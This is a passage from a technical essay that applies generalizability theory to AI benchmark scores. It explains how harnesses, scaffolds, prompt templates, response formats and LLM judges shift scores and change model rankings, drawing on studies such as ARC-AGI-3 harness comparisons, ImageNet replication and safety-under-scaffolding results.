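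Besides treating a condition as fixed or random, one can make it part of the object of measurement. This matters most for agents, systems in which a model works through a long task with tools, because the scaffold around the model has so much influence on the result. If the object of measurement is a model together with its scaffold, the scaffold's effect belongs to the universe score and there are no scaffolds to average over. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) makes the related point that people interpret the same agent score as a property of the model when they compare papers and as a property of the whole agent when they decide what to deploy, and that these interpretations are incompatible.

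### When models meet different conditions

The cancelling of shared shifts depends on the design of the test. Suppose developer A tests its model on item set I with template T, and developer B tests its own on item set J with template U. Each score is the model's universe score plus its absolute error, so the difference between the two scores is

$$X_A - X_B = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\Delta_A - \Delta_B)$$

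Each model's error includes the difficulty of its item set and the main effect of its template. These differ between the two models, so they don't cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If both developers drew their conditions independently, the error in the difference has variance $2\sigma^2(\Delta)$ instead of $2\sigma^2(\delta)$. For the invented benchmark with 500 items and one template each, the standard deviation of this error is 5.8 points, compared with 3.7 points when both models are tested under the same conditions. By Anand's formula, the smallest detectable difference rises from 7.3 to 11.4 points.

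The rules for relative error give the same answer. When each model has its own template, the template facet is nested within models. Its variance component, $\sigma^2(t{:}m) = \sigma^2(t) + \sigma^2(mt)$, has the model in its brackets, so all of it counts as relative error. Brennan gives a case where two raters mark a different task for each person, so the tasks' difficulty enters the relative error. If items and templates are both nested within models, relative and absolute error are equal. A leaderboard of such scores has a generalizability coefficient of 0.855, the same as Φ, even if people use it only for ranking.

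Developers often share some conditions but not others, for example when they use the same public questions with their own prompts. The next table gives the chance that the weaker of two models scores higher, assuming roughly normal errors.

| Items | Template | Standard deviation of the error in the gap (points) | Wrong order, true gap of 2 points | Wrong order, true gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
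| Same | Same | 3.7 | 30% | 0.4% |
| Different | Same | 4.0 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Same | Different | 5.7 | 36% | 3.8% |
| Different | Different | 5.8 | 37% | 4.3% |

When two models are 2 points apart, testing them with different templates and item sets instead of the same ones raises the chance of ranking them in the wrong order from 30% to 37%. When they are 10 points apart, the chance rises from almost zero to about 1 in 23. Nearly all of the increase comes from the templates. Different item sets matter little here because each model's score averages over 500 items but uses only one randomly drawn template.

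These percentages apply if the developers chose their conditions at random. A developer that tries several set-ups and publishes the best result adds an error that always favors its own model, and $2\sigma^2(\Delta)$ doesn't include that error.

A constant correction won't repair the comparison either, unless the difference between set-ups is the same for every model. In *dQwen3.5* (2026), four models scored lower on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, under a new test set-up than in their developers' reports. The drops were 0.7, 1.9, 4.3 and 13.4 points, so adding the same number to all four scores would not restore the published ones.

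On some leaderboards, certain models share a scaffold and others don't, so the design is neither crossed nor nested. Job performance researchers have the same problem when two employees share some but not all of their raters. *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* proposes a reliability estimate for such designs, called G(q,k), which also works for crossed and nested ones. In simulations it was at least as precise as the usual correlations. Its advantage grew as the groups of raters overlapped more, and as the raters' main effects grew relative to the true differences between the people rated.

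### Self-reported scores in practice

Developers often compare models scored under different conditions. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports, and they reran the rivals under one set-up in only eight. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run the other model, but readers then need to know which scores are copies.

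Even the number of problems scored has varied on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model must fix. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports 74.9% for GPT-5, leaving out 23 problems whose solutions did not reliably pass on OpenAI's own computers. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 problems and its later models on all 500, while Epoch, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, uses 484.

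This matters less than it seems to. GPT-5 would have scored 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing problems and 76.1% if it had solved them all, but neither is likely. If the missing problems were a random selection, leaving them out would shift all models' scores by only about 0.2 points, assuming the item component of the invented benchmark. Epoch estimates that its own 16 exclusions would change GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%, and at least one model had already solved 11 of those 16 problems.

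The scaffold matters more. When Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch re-evaluated the key models and removed the older results from its default graph so that the models shown there were comparable again.

A prominent comparison in September 2026 mixed scaffolds. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a table of scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", and the changes do not specifically target the test.

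ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried Astra in two harnesses. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scores 62.7% with the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for all models and lets each decide which notes to keep. It scores 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* by the technology news site TNW. TNW had earlier published 99.9% against 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

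The 92.1-point gap in OpenAI's table therefore has two parts. Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points under the Standard harness, and the change of harness adds 37.2 points to Astra's score. Astra is ahead either way, but the harness mismatch accounts for 40% of the apparent lead.

Without a score for Sol under the adapter, it is impossible to say how much of the 37.2 points is a shared shift and how much is an interaction. If the adapter helped both models equally, the true lead would be 54.9 points under either harness. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, which suggests that other models gain from a better harness too. But that is a different harness, and the 0-to-100 scale leaves strong models less room to gain.

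The harness also changes how much other conditions matter. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% under the adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored higher under the adapter than at any setting under the Standard harness. The table covers only one model, so we can't tell whether this pattern is common to all models.

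ARC Prize plans to list results for both harnesses on its leaderboard, each labelled. It recommends the Standard harness for "apples-to-apples" comparison between providers, and the theory supports this because every model in that column runs on the same harness, which makes it a crossed design. The Provider Adapter is a different condition for each provider, since it uses the context-management features that the provider designed for its own models. Two OpenAI models in the Provider Adapter column can be compared fairly because they share a harness, but the difference in score between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model includes the difference between their harnesses. This is a problem unless the reader wants to compare each model together with its provider's software.

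## Interactions and the stability of model rankings

When every model is tested under the same conditions, only interactions can put the models in the wrong order. Whether they do depends on their size relative to the real differences between the models. Image classifiers of the 2010s kept nearly the same order when researchers replaced the test images, but recent language models often change places from one benchmark to the next.

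### Image classifiers on new images

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks have driven progress because model rankings replicate. The model that leads on one dataset usually leads on another, but a model's accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on the other, even if the two are similar. Hardt therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

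Much of his evidence concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used through most of the 2010s to test whether a program could name the object in a picture. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set by repeating the original procedure. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and hired workers on the same online platform to check the labels under the original instructions. They kept 10,000 images and used them to test classifiers from about a decade of research.

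They put the drop in accuracy at 11% to 14%, though two of the eight classifiers in their summary table lost slightly less.

| Classifier | Original images (%) | New images (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, original | Rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 11.9 | 23 | 24 |
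| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 11.8 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

The two test sets are conditions of a facet, so the estimators for a crossed table apply. For these eight classifiers they give variance components of about 276 for models, 66 for test sets and 0.3 for the interaction, in squared percentage points. A single test set then has a generalizability coefficient of 0.999 and a Φ of 0.81. These figures are rough, because two test sets are very few to estimate a variance component from and the classifiers differ widely in quality. Still, almost all of the change in scores between the test sets was a shift shared by the classifiers.

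Even an interaction this small can change the order of closely matched models. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the original images, but its accuracy fell by 0.4 points more than NASNet's on the new ones. Both scored 72.2% there, with NASNet ahead before rounding. Another table in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* gives results for an easier selection of images and top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five guesses. The 13 best classifiers lost only 0.5 to 1.0 points in that table, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

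Across all the classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on the original ImageNet images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny images that Recht and colleagues rebuilt in the same way, the figure was 1.7. Better classifiers therefore tended to lose fewer points, an interaction that widens the gaps between models without reversing them. Whether better classifiers lose less depends on the scale, however. In log-odds, PNASNet, the better classifier, dropped by 0.62 and AlexNet by 0.50.

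Recht and colleagues wanted to check whether years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the scores. Later classifiers lost the least accuracy on new images, whereas tuning would have produced an interaction in which they lost the most, because their developers had more chances to adapt to the original images. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder for all the classifiers, and they recovered nearly the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest new images.

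A copy of ImageNet is a mild test of Hardt's claim, so he and a colleague, Salaudeen, built a harder one. Their dataset, ImageNot, consists of noisy web material and matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they trained six well-known learning algorithms on it and found gains similar to those on ImageNet. Hardt reports that the algorithms ranked in the same order on both datasets. Six algorithms can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance.

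Salaudeen and Hardt trained every classifier from scratch on the new data, so their experiment compares methods of building classifiers. The result shows that the better methods stay better on other images, but it is not evidence that a trained model would keep its rank on a task it was not trained on.

### Tabular and language models

The ICML 2026 paper *Are Tabular Foundation Model Rankings Reliable?* applies generalizability theory to models that make predictions from database tables. It covers 48 tasks from 14 datasets and up to 35 models from 11 families. For each dataset, it splits the variance in scores into differences between models, differences between tasks, model-by-task interaction and sampling error. The generalizability coefficient exceeded 0.80 on only two of the 14 datasets.

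On one dataset, rel-stack, the interaction made up 81.2% of the variance. Even if the remaining 18.8% were all differences between models, the coefficient for a single task would be 0.188, and reaching 0.80 would take at least 18 tasks. The 14 datasets average between three and four tasks each.

More test items would not help, since the researchers could remove 80% to 99% of the items and still get nearly the same ranking, with a correlation above 0.90. As with templates, only more tasks would average out a model's affinity for a particular task.

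In *AI Cartography*, Michael Hardy and colleagues studied more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released language models. They grouped the scores by benchmark, by the contributor who submitted the model, by the model's architecture and by how its developers had tuned it for use. Benchmarks accounted for by far the most variance in scores. Contributors accounted for about 9%, more than either architecture or tuning.

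That 9% measures how much the entries of different contributors differ as groups. It is not an interaction, because each entry has only one contributor and so no model can be tested under several. Some contributors may train better models, and others may train on material that resembles the test. Hardy and colleagues warn against a causal reading, because the grouping also reflects factors such as missing documentation.

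Their analysis of model size is more relevant to rankings. They fitted a line for how scores rise with size and let its slope vary between groups. The reliability of the slope, which is the square of the average slope divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the group slopes, was 0.53. The standard deviation of the slopes was therefore about 94% of the average slope, so extra size helps a great deal in some groups and hardly at all in others. When they separated out a general ability common to all the benchmarks, the reliability of its slope was 0.97. Size predicts that general ability well, and most of the instability is specific to individual benchmarks or groups of models.

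Many entries are also adapted, merged or compressed copies of a few base models, so 4,000 such entries contain much less information than 4,000 independent models would.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, looked for the cause of the disagreement. They ranked 61 language models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared every pair of rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks ordered a pair of models differently 24% of the time on average.

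Some of those cases are near-ties that chance could reverse. For two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions Open and ARC Challenge, the researchers adjusted the rankings to agree as closely as the confidence intervals allowed, but the rankings still differed substantially.

They then fine-tuned every model for each benchmark before testing it, continuing its training on a small set of the benchmark's training questions. Each model made five passes through the same examples at each of three learning rates, and the researchers kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They ended up with 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average τ rose to 0.76, so two benchmarks now ordered 12% of model pairs differently on average, down from 24%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Natural Questions Open had been an outlier, but its average τ with the other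 benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues reported this result as the share of variance explained by one underlying dimension, the one that best accounts for the models' scores on all 24 benchmarks. It explained 70% of the variance before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards. Within the Qwen family, it explained 93%.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is the spread of the models. Models that differ widely are easier to rank, as the ten-point and two-point spreads in the 500-item example showed, and the ImageNet classifiers ranged from 21% to 83%. But the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their rankings still disagreed. A wide spread apparently does not keep a ranking stable if the interactions are also large.

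Differences in training are a more plausible explanation. The ImageNet classifiers learned from the same labelled pictures, while language models learn from different mixtures of text, many of them undisclosed. One model may have seen thousands of questions like those on a given benchmark and another almost none. When Zhang and colleagues changed only this exposure, keeping the models and benchmarks the same, the disagreement halved. No other comparison here isolates a cause as well.

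Besides equalising what the models had seen, fine-tuning may have taught them the answer format, which matters for small models that get no examples in the prompt. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, which may have increased the agreement they found. They tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

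It also matters whether the new test is of the same kind as the old one. Recht and colleagues copied the original task, and ImageNot is still image classification, whereas the 24 language benchmarks include grammar, medicine and arithmetic. But benchmarks on the same subject did not always agree closely. Before fine-tuning, commonsense benchmarks agreed better with each other (an average τ of 0.68) than with any other group, but the two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55, lower than the average of 0.64 between mathematics and commonsense benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised τ to 0.84 between the two mathematics benchmarks and to an average of 0.72 between mathematics and commonsense benchmarks, but commonsense benchmarks then agreed better with question-answering benchmarks (0.81) than with each other (0.76).

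Fine-tuning also changes the universe score, which then measures what a model could do after adaptation. That suits a company that plans to adapt the model anyway. Someone who will use the model as released cares about the differences that fine-tuning removes. To that user, a model that has practised arithmetic is better at arithmetic, and Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models without fine-tuning remains useful for this purpose.

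Hardt doesn't extend his claim to today's leaderboards. He writes that the stability of the ImageNet era does not carry over to benchmarks that combine many tasks. He adds that, because of how the tasks are combined, adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order at the top.

If a leaderboard counts wins, adding a model can change how two others rank against each other. Suppose A beats B on one benchmark and B beats A on another, so they tie. Then a weak model joins, loses to both on the first benchmark, and beats A but not B on the second. B now has three wins and A has two. Averaging scores avoids this, because the weak model's score doesn't enter any other model's average.

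### Safety scores under four scaffolds

Safety benchmarks usually test a bare model, with a prompt going in and an answer coming out, while many companies put the model inside a scaffold. To find out whether the scores carry over, Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models from six developers in their versions of February 2026. The items came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ, 800 questions that test for social bias
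- TruthfulQA, 817 questions on which people often hold misconceptions
- a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench, 500 prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones
- 500 sycophancy questions, in which the user expresses an opinion and the model can either go along with it or resist

Each model answered each item directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the draft answer, and the first may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the results.

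Gringras registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and he analysed 60,112 answers. The design is crossed, except that Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy data. The service he used had answered those questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, so he discarded the answers.

Over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe. The figure was 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had set a two-point margin in advance and judged ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold equivalent to direct prompting. But an average over models estimates only the main effect of a scaffold. With the multi-agent scaffold, Llama 4 Maverick gained 3.8 points, while GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each lost 3.9.

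Map-reduce nearly closed the largest gap among the five models with complete data. When run directly, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% and Llama 4 scored 67.0%, a lead of 18.2 points. Under map-reduce, Opus lost 15.5 points and Llama 4 gained 0.9, which cut the lead to 1.8 points and moved Llama 4 from last place to second.

The sycophancy questions show the interaction most clearly. The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion.

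| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) | Rank, direct | Rank, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 | 5 | 5 |

With map-reduce, the average change is about half a point, but the standard deviation of the changes is 12.9 points. With the new images, the average change for the eight ImageNet classifiers was 11.5 points and the standard deviation was 0.8. Map-reduce is therefore the more serious disturbance to a ranking, although its average change is much smaller.

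Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions. When a sub-question repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Opus's sub-questions repeated such details in about half the cases, and Llama 4's in about a quarter. Gringras did this analysis after seeing the results and does not claim that the repetition caused the sycophancy.

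Part of the map-reduce effect arises because the scaffold almost always drops the answer options when it splits a multiple-choice question into sub-questions. When Gringras restored the options for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, Opus gave 186 safe answers, compared with 157 under the original map-reduce and 189 when asked directly. Of the five models he retested, four regained between 40% and 91% of their loss, and Llama 4 regained none. Unreadable answers, which count as unsafe, also explain some of Opus's decline. Its score on the three multiple-choice benchmarks fell by 14.7 points with those answers included and 10.7 points without them.

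He had also built much of the test software with Opus, one of the models under test. When Opus is excluded, the average loss under map-reduce falls from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the remaining models still respond differently to the scaffolds.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same 220 items as both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The format changed scores on most of the benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test included for comparison. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the difference in marking.

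On MMLU, the format mostly shifted all the models' scores together, since every model scored 7 to 11 points higher with multiple choice. On sycophancy, the format caused both a large shift and a large interaction. Removing the options raised GPT-5.2's score from 57.1% to 60.0% and Opus's from 42.1% to 75.0%. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five models with the options, but Opus was the least sycophantic without them.

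### The variance table

Gringras also divided the variance of single answers in the main study among its sources. The last column below is based on the distinction between shared shifts and interactions.

| Source | Share of variance | Effect on a ranking when all models meet the same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% | None |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% | Can change the order |
| Model | 1.5% | The differences a ranking should show |
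| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% | None |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% | Can change the order |
| Scaffold | 0.5% | None |
| Remainder | 77.6% | Mostly chance in single answers; shrinks with more items |

He emphasises that the choice of benchmark explains about 33 times as much variance as the choice of scaffold. This ratio is irrelevant to a ranking, because differences in difficulty between benchmarks or between scaffolds shift every model's score equally. Only the rows that include the model matter for a ranking, and in those the interaction between model and benchmark (1.9% of the variance) is larger than the overall differences between models (1.5%).

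The scaffold's 0.5% looks negligible mainly because individual right-or-wrong answers vary so much by chance. Averaging over hundreds of items removes most of that variation. Gringras gives the same warning. For DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA, scores with the best and worst scaffolds differ by 47.5 points.

### What G = 0.251 measures

To test whether one overall safety score is reliable, Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient (G), with models as the object of measurement and both scaffolds and benchmarks treated as random. He left out Gemini because it was missing a benchmark, which gave him 80 averages from five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. G was 0.251.

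He resampled the five models with replacement 10,000 times and got a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Other choices changed the estimate a lot, to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. The simulations that Shavelson and Webb cite would suggest that five models and four conditions per facet are very few for this kind of estimate.

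Gringras concludes that a single composite score is no basis for a go/no-go decision about deploying a model. The advice may be sound, but G is the wrong index to support it, because G includes only relative error. A go/no-go decision compares one model with a fixed threshold, which depends on absolute error.

If five models all had a universe score of exactly 95% and the developers required 80%, G would be zero because there would be no differences to rank, but nearly every pass/fail decision would be right. If every scaffold except direct prompting lowered every model's score by 20 points, G would not change, but a model that passed with direct prompting could fail when a company deployed it with another scaffold.

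The relative standard error is more informative. Gringras gives the variance component for models as about 0.00069, which is a standard deviation of 2.6 points. With a G of 0.251, the relative error variance must be about 0.00206, so the standard error is 4.5 points. The error in a model's standing is therefore larger than the typical difference between models, which is a good reason not to rank these five by their composite scores.

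Φ would also count the shared shifts as error. Gringras doesn't report it, but his averages allow a rough estimate. With direct prompting, the models scored 33.8% on sycophancy, 74.5% on XSTest and OR-Bench, 83.5% on TruthfulQA and 90.8% on BBQ. The variance of these four figures is about 0.065, and averaging over four benchmarks divides it by four, to 0.016. Adding this to the error variance gives a Φ of about 0.04 and an absolute standard error of about 13 points, before counting the shifts from scaffolds.

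The 13 points come mostly from the sycophancy questions being harder than the bias questions, so they strengthen the case against the composite less than they seem to. They are an estimate of how far a composite might move if someone drew four other safety benchmarks at random, which makes sense only if the benchmarks are interchangeable samples of one quantity.

Gringras treats the benchmarks as random because he wants to know whether a model would keep its position if they changed. That is reasonable if the claim is that one model is "safer" than another in general, including on properties nobody has tested. But he chose the four benchmarks because they cover distinct properties, and they are not a sample from a larger pool. He also writes that each benchmark defines safety differently and that the pooled figure is a summary index, and on that view the benchmarks are fixed.

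Treating the benchmarks as fixed, like treating the template as fixed, moves their interaction with models from the error to the universe-score variance. Gringras reports that this interaction makes up 58.8% of the random variance, and that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would give a G of 0.51. If the 58.8% refers to the terms that involve models, these figures imply that the interaction contributes about 0.0017 of the 0.0021 relative error variance. In that case, fixing the benchmarks raises the coefficient from 0.25 to about 0.88, although this figure is also uncertain because there are only five models.

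Neither figure is enough to decide whether to deploy a model. Even when a composite is reliable over four fixed benchmarks, a high score for avoiding bias can make up for a low score on refusing harmful requests, so a company that cares about both needs a separate requirement for each. Gringras proposes something similar, a scorecard that doesn't depend on the value of G and gives a result for every benchmark and scaffold, with no overall index.

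Each entry on it would still have its own absolute error, part of which is missing from his 80 averages. Three of the four benchmarks used only multiple-choice questions, so response format was a hidden fixed facet. With a cut-off of 60%, Opus would fail on its multiple-choice score for resisting sycophancy (42.1%) and pass on its open-ended score for the same items (75.0%). G and Φ, as calculated from the main study, do not count any of that difference as error.

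## Shared shifts and the stability of absolute scores

A test with only multiple-choice items gives no hint of how the models would score on open-ended ones. The same goes for any condition that stays the same throughout a test. With one template, the sum for model m's score regroups as

$$X_{mt} = (\mu + \nu_t) + (\nu_m + \nu_{mt})$$

If a benchmark's template lowers every model's score by ten points, the table of scores is the same as for a benchmark that is ten points harder, so no statistic calculated from the table can distinguish the two cases. The ranking doesn't reveal a shared shift either. When researchers replaced the ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell by about 11 points but the order of the models hardly changed, so nobody could have predicted the drop from the original leaderboard.

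A template's wording, a lenient judge, a change in the scoring rule, a different scaffold or a batch of faulty items can raise or lower every model's score. The size of the effect can differ between models, and it does in most of the cases below.

### Standard errors from a single setup

Few benchmarks measure the effect of their own setup. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) surveyed ten benchmarks, including MMLU, SWE-bench and Chatbot Arena, and found that none separates out the variance due to prompts or temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When these benchmarks report an interval around a score, it usually accounts only for the choice of items.

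Messing ran three experiments to find out what such intervals leave out. In each, he crossed the items with five prompt wordings, three temperatures and three models, and repeated every call eight times.

- On 200 MMLU questions, the three models answered and a program marked the answers.
- For safety, three models judged whether 141 answers to hazardous requests were safe. Four other models had written the answers.
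- For ideology, three models rated 150 pieces of text for conservatism on a scale from 1 to 5.

Each experiment has 45 possible setups, each combining one wording, one temperature and one model. For each setup, Messing calculated the usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. He then checked whether the resulting 95% interval contained the average over all the setups or, for MMLU, the model's own average. He repeated the check with a standard error that includes the other variance components.

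| Experiment | Usual standard error too small by | Usual intervals that contained the average | Intervals with all components that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety classification | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Ideology ratings | 41% | 49% | 93% |

For the ideology ratings, only 22 of the 45 usual intervals contained the average, when about 43 should have.

The MMLU intervals were the furthest off in width, yet they contained the average as often as the wider ones did. Messing attributes this to wording having little effect on two of the three models. The check was also easier to pass because he compared each setup with an average over the same items. The usual interval is wide enough to allow for a different draw of questions. Since the questions stayed the same, the extra width covered some of the shift from the wording.

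His variance components show roughly where the 57% comes from. In a single MMLU answer, the prompt's main effect accounts for 0.5% of the variance and the interaction between prompt and model for 1.5%. The components that involve items are much larger, but averaging over 200 questions shrinks them to a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Averaging over questions does not shrink the two prompt components, which together contribute 5.4 points. The full standard error is therefore 5.9 points, while the usual formula gives only 2.4. With all 14,079 MMLU questions, the usual formula would give 0.3 points, but the prompt's wording would still contribute 5.4.

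The shared shift is the smaller part of those 5.4 points. The main effect of wording has a standard deviation of 2.7 points and the interaction between wording and model 4.6, so a change of wording on MMLU could change the models' ranking as well as their absolute scores. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only five wordings and three models. Messing considers his estimates of prompt effects a lower bound, because a language model produced the variants by paraphrasing one instruction, and other researchers might have written more varied ones.

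Repeating the same questions with the same wording does little to reduce this error. With the same number of calls, a design that switched to new wordings after using all 200 questions had about half the error of a design that used one wording throughout.

Messing simulated how often the usual 95% interval contains the true average as a test grows. He gave wording, temperature and judge equal variances to make the effect of each visible, and the exact percentages depend on that choice. With one wording, one temperature and one judge, the interval contained the true average in 45% of runs with 20 items and in 5% of runs with 2,000, because the larger test's interval was a tenth as wide but its score was just as far off. Using three wordings and estimating their effect raised the share of intervals containing the true average to about 52%, adding three judges raised it to about 84%, and adding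 three temperatures raised it to 95%.

### Lenient judges and judges who disagree

A judge that marks every answer half a point too high has a main effect. Judges can also give the same average mark but disagree about which answers deserve a high one, which is an interaction between judge and item. Adding items reduces the error from the interaction but not from the main effect.

In the safety experiment, the interaction between item and judge made up 43.9% of the variance, more than any other component. The judges called 94% of answers safe and disagreed about the rest. Messing projects that doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the overall safety rate by 38.7%, and that using one judge instead of three would increase it by 106%.

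The ideology ratings contain both kinds of error. The table shows how much each contributes to the average rating when one judge does all the rating.

| Source | Variance of one rating | Standard deviation in the average, 150 items | Same, 1,500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 0.880 | 0.077 | 0.024 |
| Item × judge | 0.155 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Judge | 0.021 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

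In a single rating, the interaction has more than seven times the variance of the main effect. In the average over 150 items, the main effect is the larger source of error, with a standard deviation 4.5 times that of the interaction. With 1,500 items, the ratio is 14.

Developers can take advantage of a shift that large. Messing simulated a developer who tries ten setups and reports the best one, which raised the average rating by 0.26 on the five-point scale. Differences in judges' leniency accounted for 73% of the variance that made this gain possible. Averaging over eight wordings with one judge would cut the gain by only 12%, while using three judges with one wording would cut it by 30%.

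Sometimes the judges differ so much that their average means little. Messing also had them choose between two texts, A and B, instead of rating one. Depending on the setup, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose A 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55% to 71%. He left this experiment out of the comparison of intervals because no interval around a single judge's result would sensibly describe where the three-judge average lies.

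More capable judges did not agree more closely. When Messing gave 24 safety items to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the interaction between item and judge rose from 23.8% of the variance to 60.6%, and the main effect of judge rose from 0.1% to 4.0%.

When one judge marks all the models, its general leniency cancels in the ranking. The effect of the interaction between item and judge is harder to determine, because each item in the safety experiment is a question together with one model's answer. A judge may be strict about a particular question, which affects every model that answered it, or it may favour one model's style, which affects only that model. Messing's item-by-judge component combines the two.

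A judge's leniency can raise some answers' scores more than others. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten elements. He had constructed the answers, so he knew which elements each contained. Among the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge credited an absent element 10.4% of the time and missed a present one 0.1% of the time, which made its totals 0.46 elements too high on average. At those rates, an answer with two of the ten elements gains about 0.8 elements and an answer with nine gains about 0.1. The leniency raises scores and narrows the gaps between answers, but it seldom reverses their order.

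The reliability statistics did not reveal this. The judge's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, although Zhu attributes that near-match partly to a chance clustering of the judge's errors that raised the coefficient.

### A larger shift with the same ranking

Zhu simulated shifts in all the scores caused by the wording of the judge's instructions. Each scenario had 200 simulated studies, and in each study the judge scored 210 responses under three phrasings. The object of measurement is the response rather than the model, and Φ refers to scores from a single phrasing.

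| Scenario | Variance of responses | Variance of phrasings | Residual variance | Generalizability coefficient | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing makes no difference | 0.994 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.917 | 0.916 |
| Small effect | 0.994 | 0.039 | 0.090 | 0.917 | 0.886 |
| Large effect | 0.994 | 0.365 | 0.090 | 0.917 | 0.721 |
| No residual variation | 0.996 | 0.177 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.865 |

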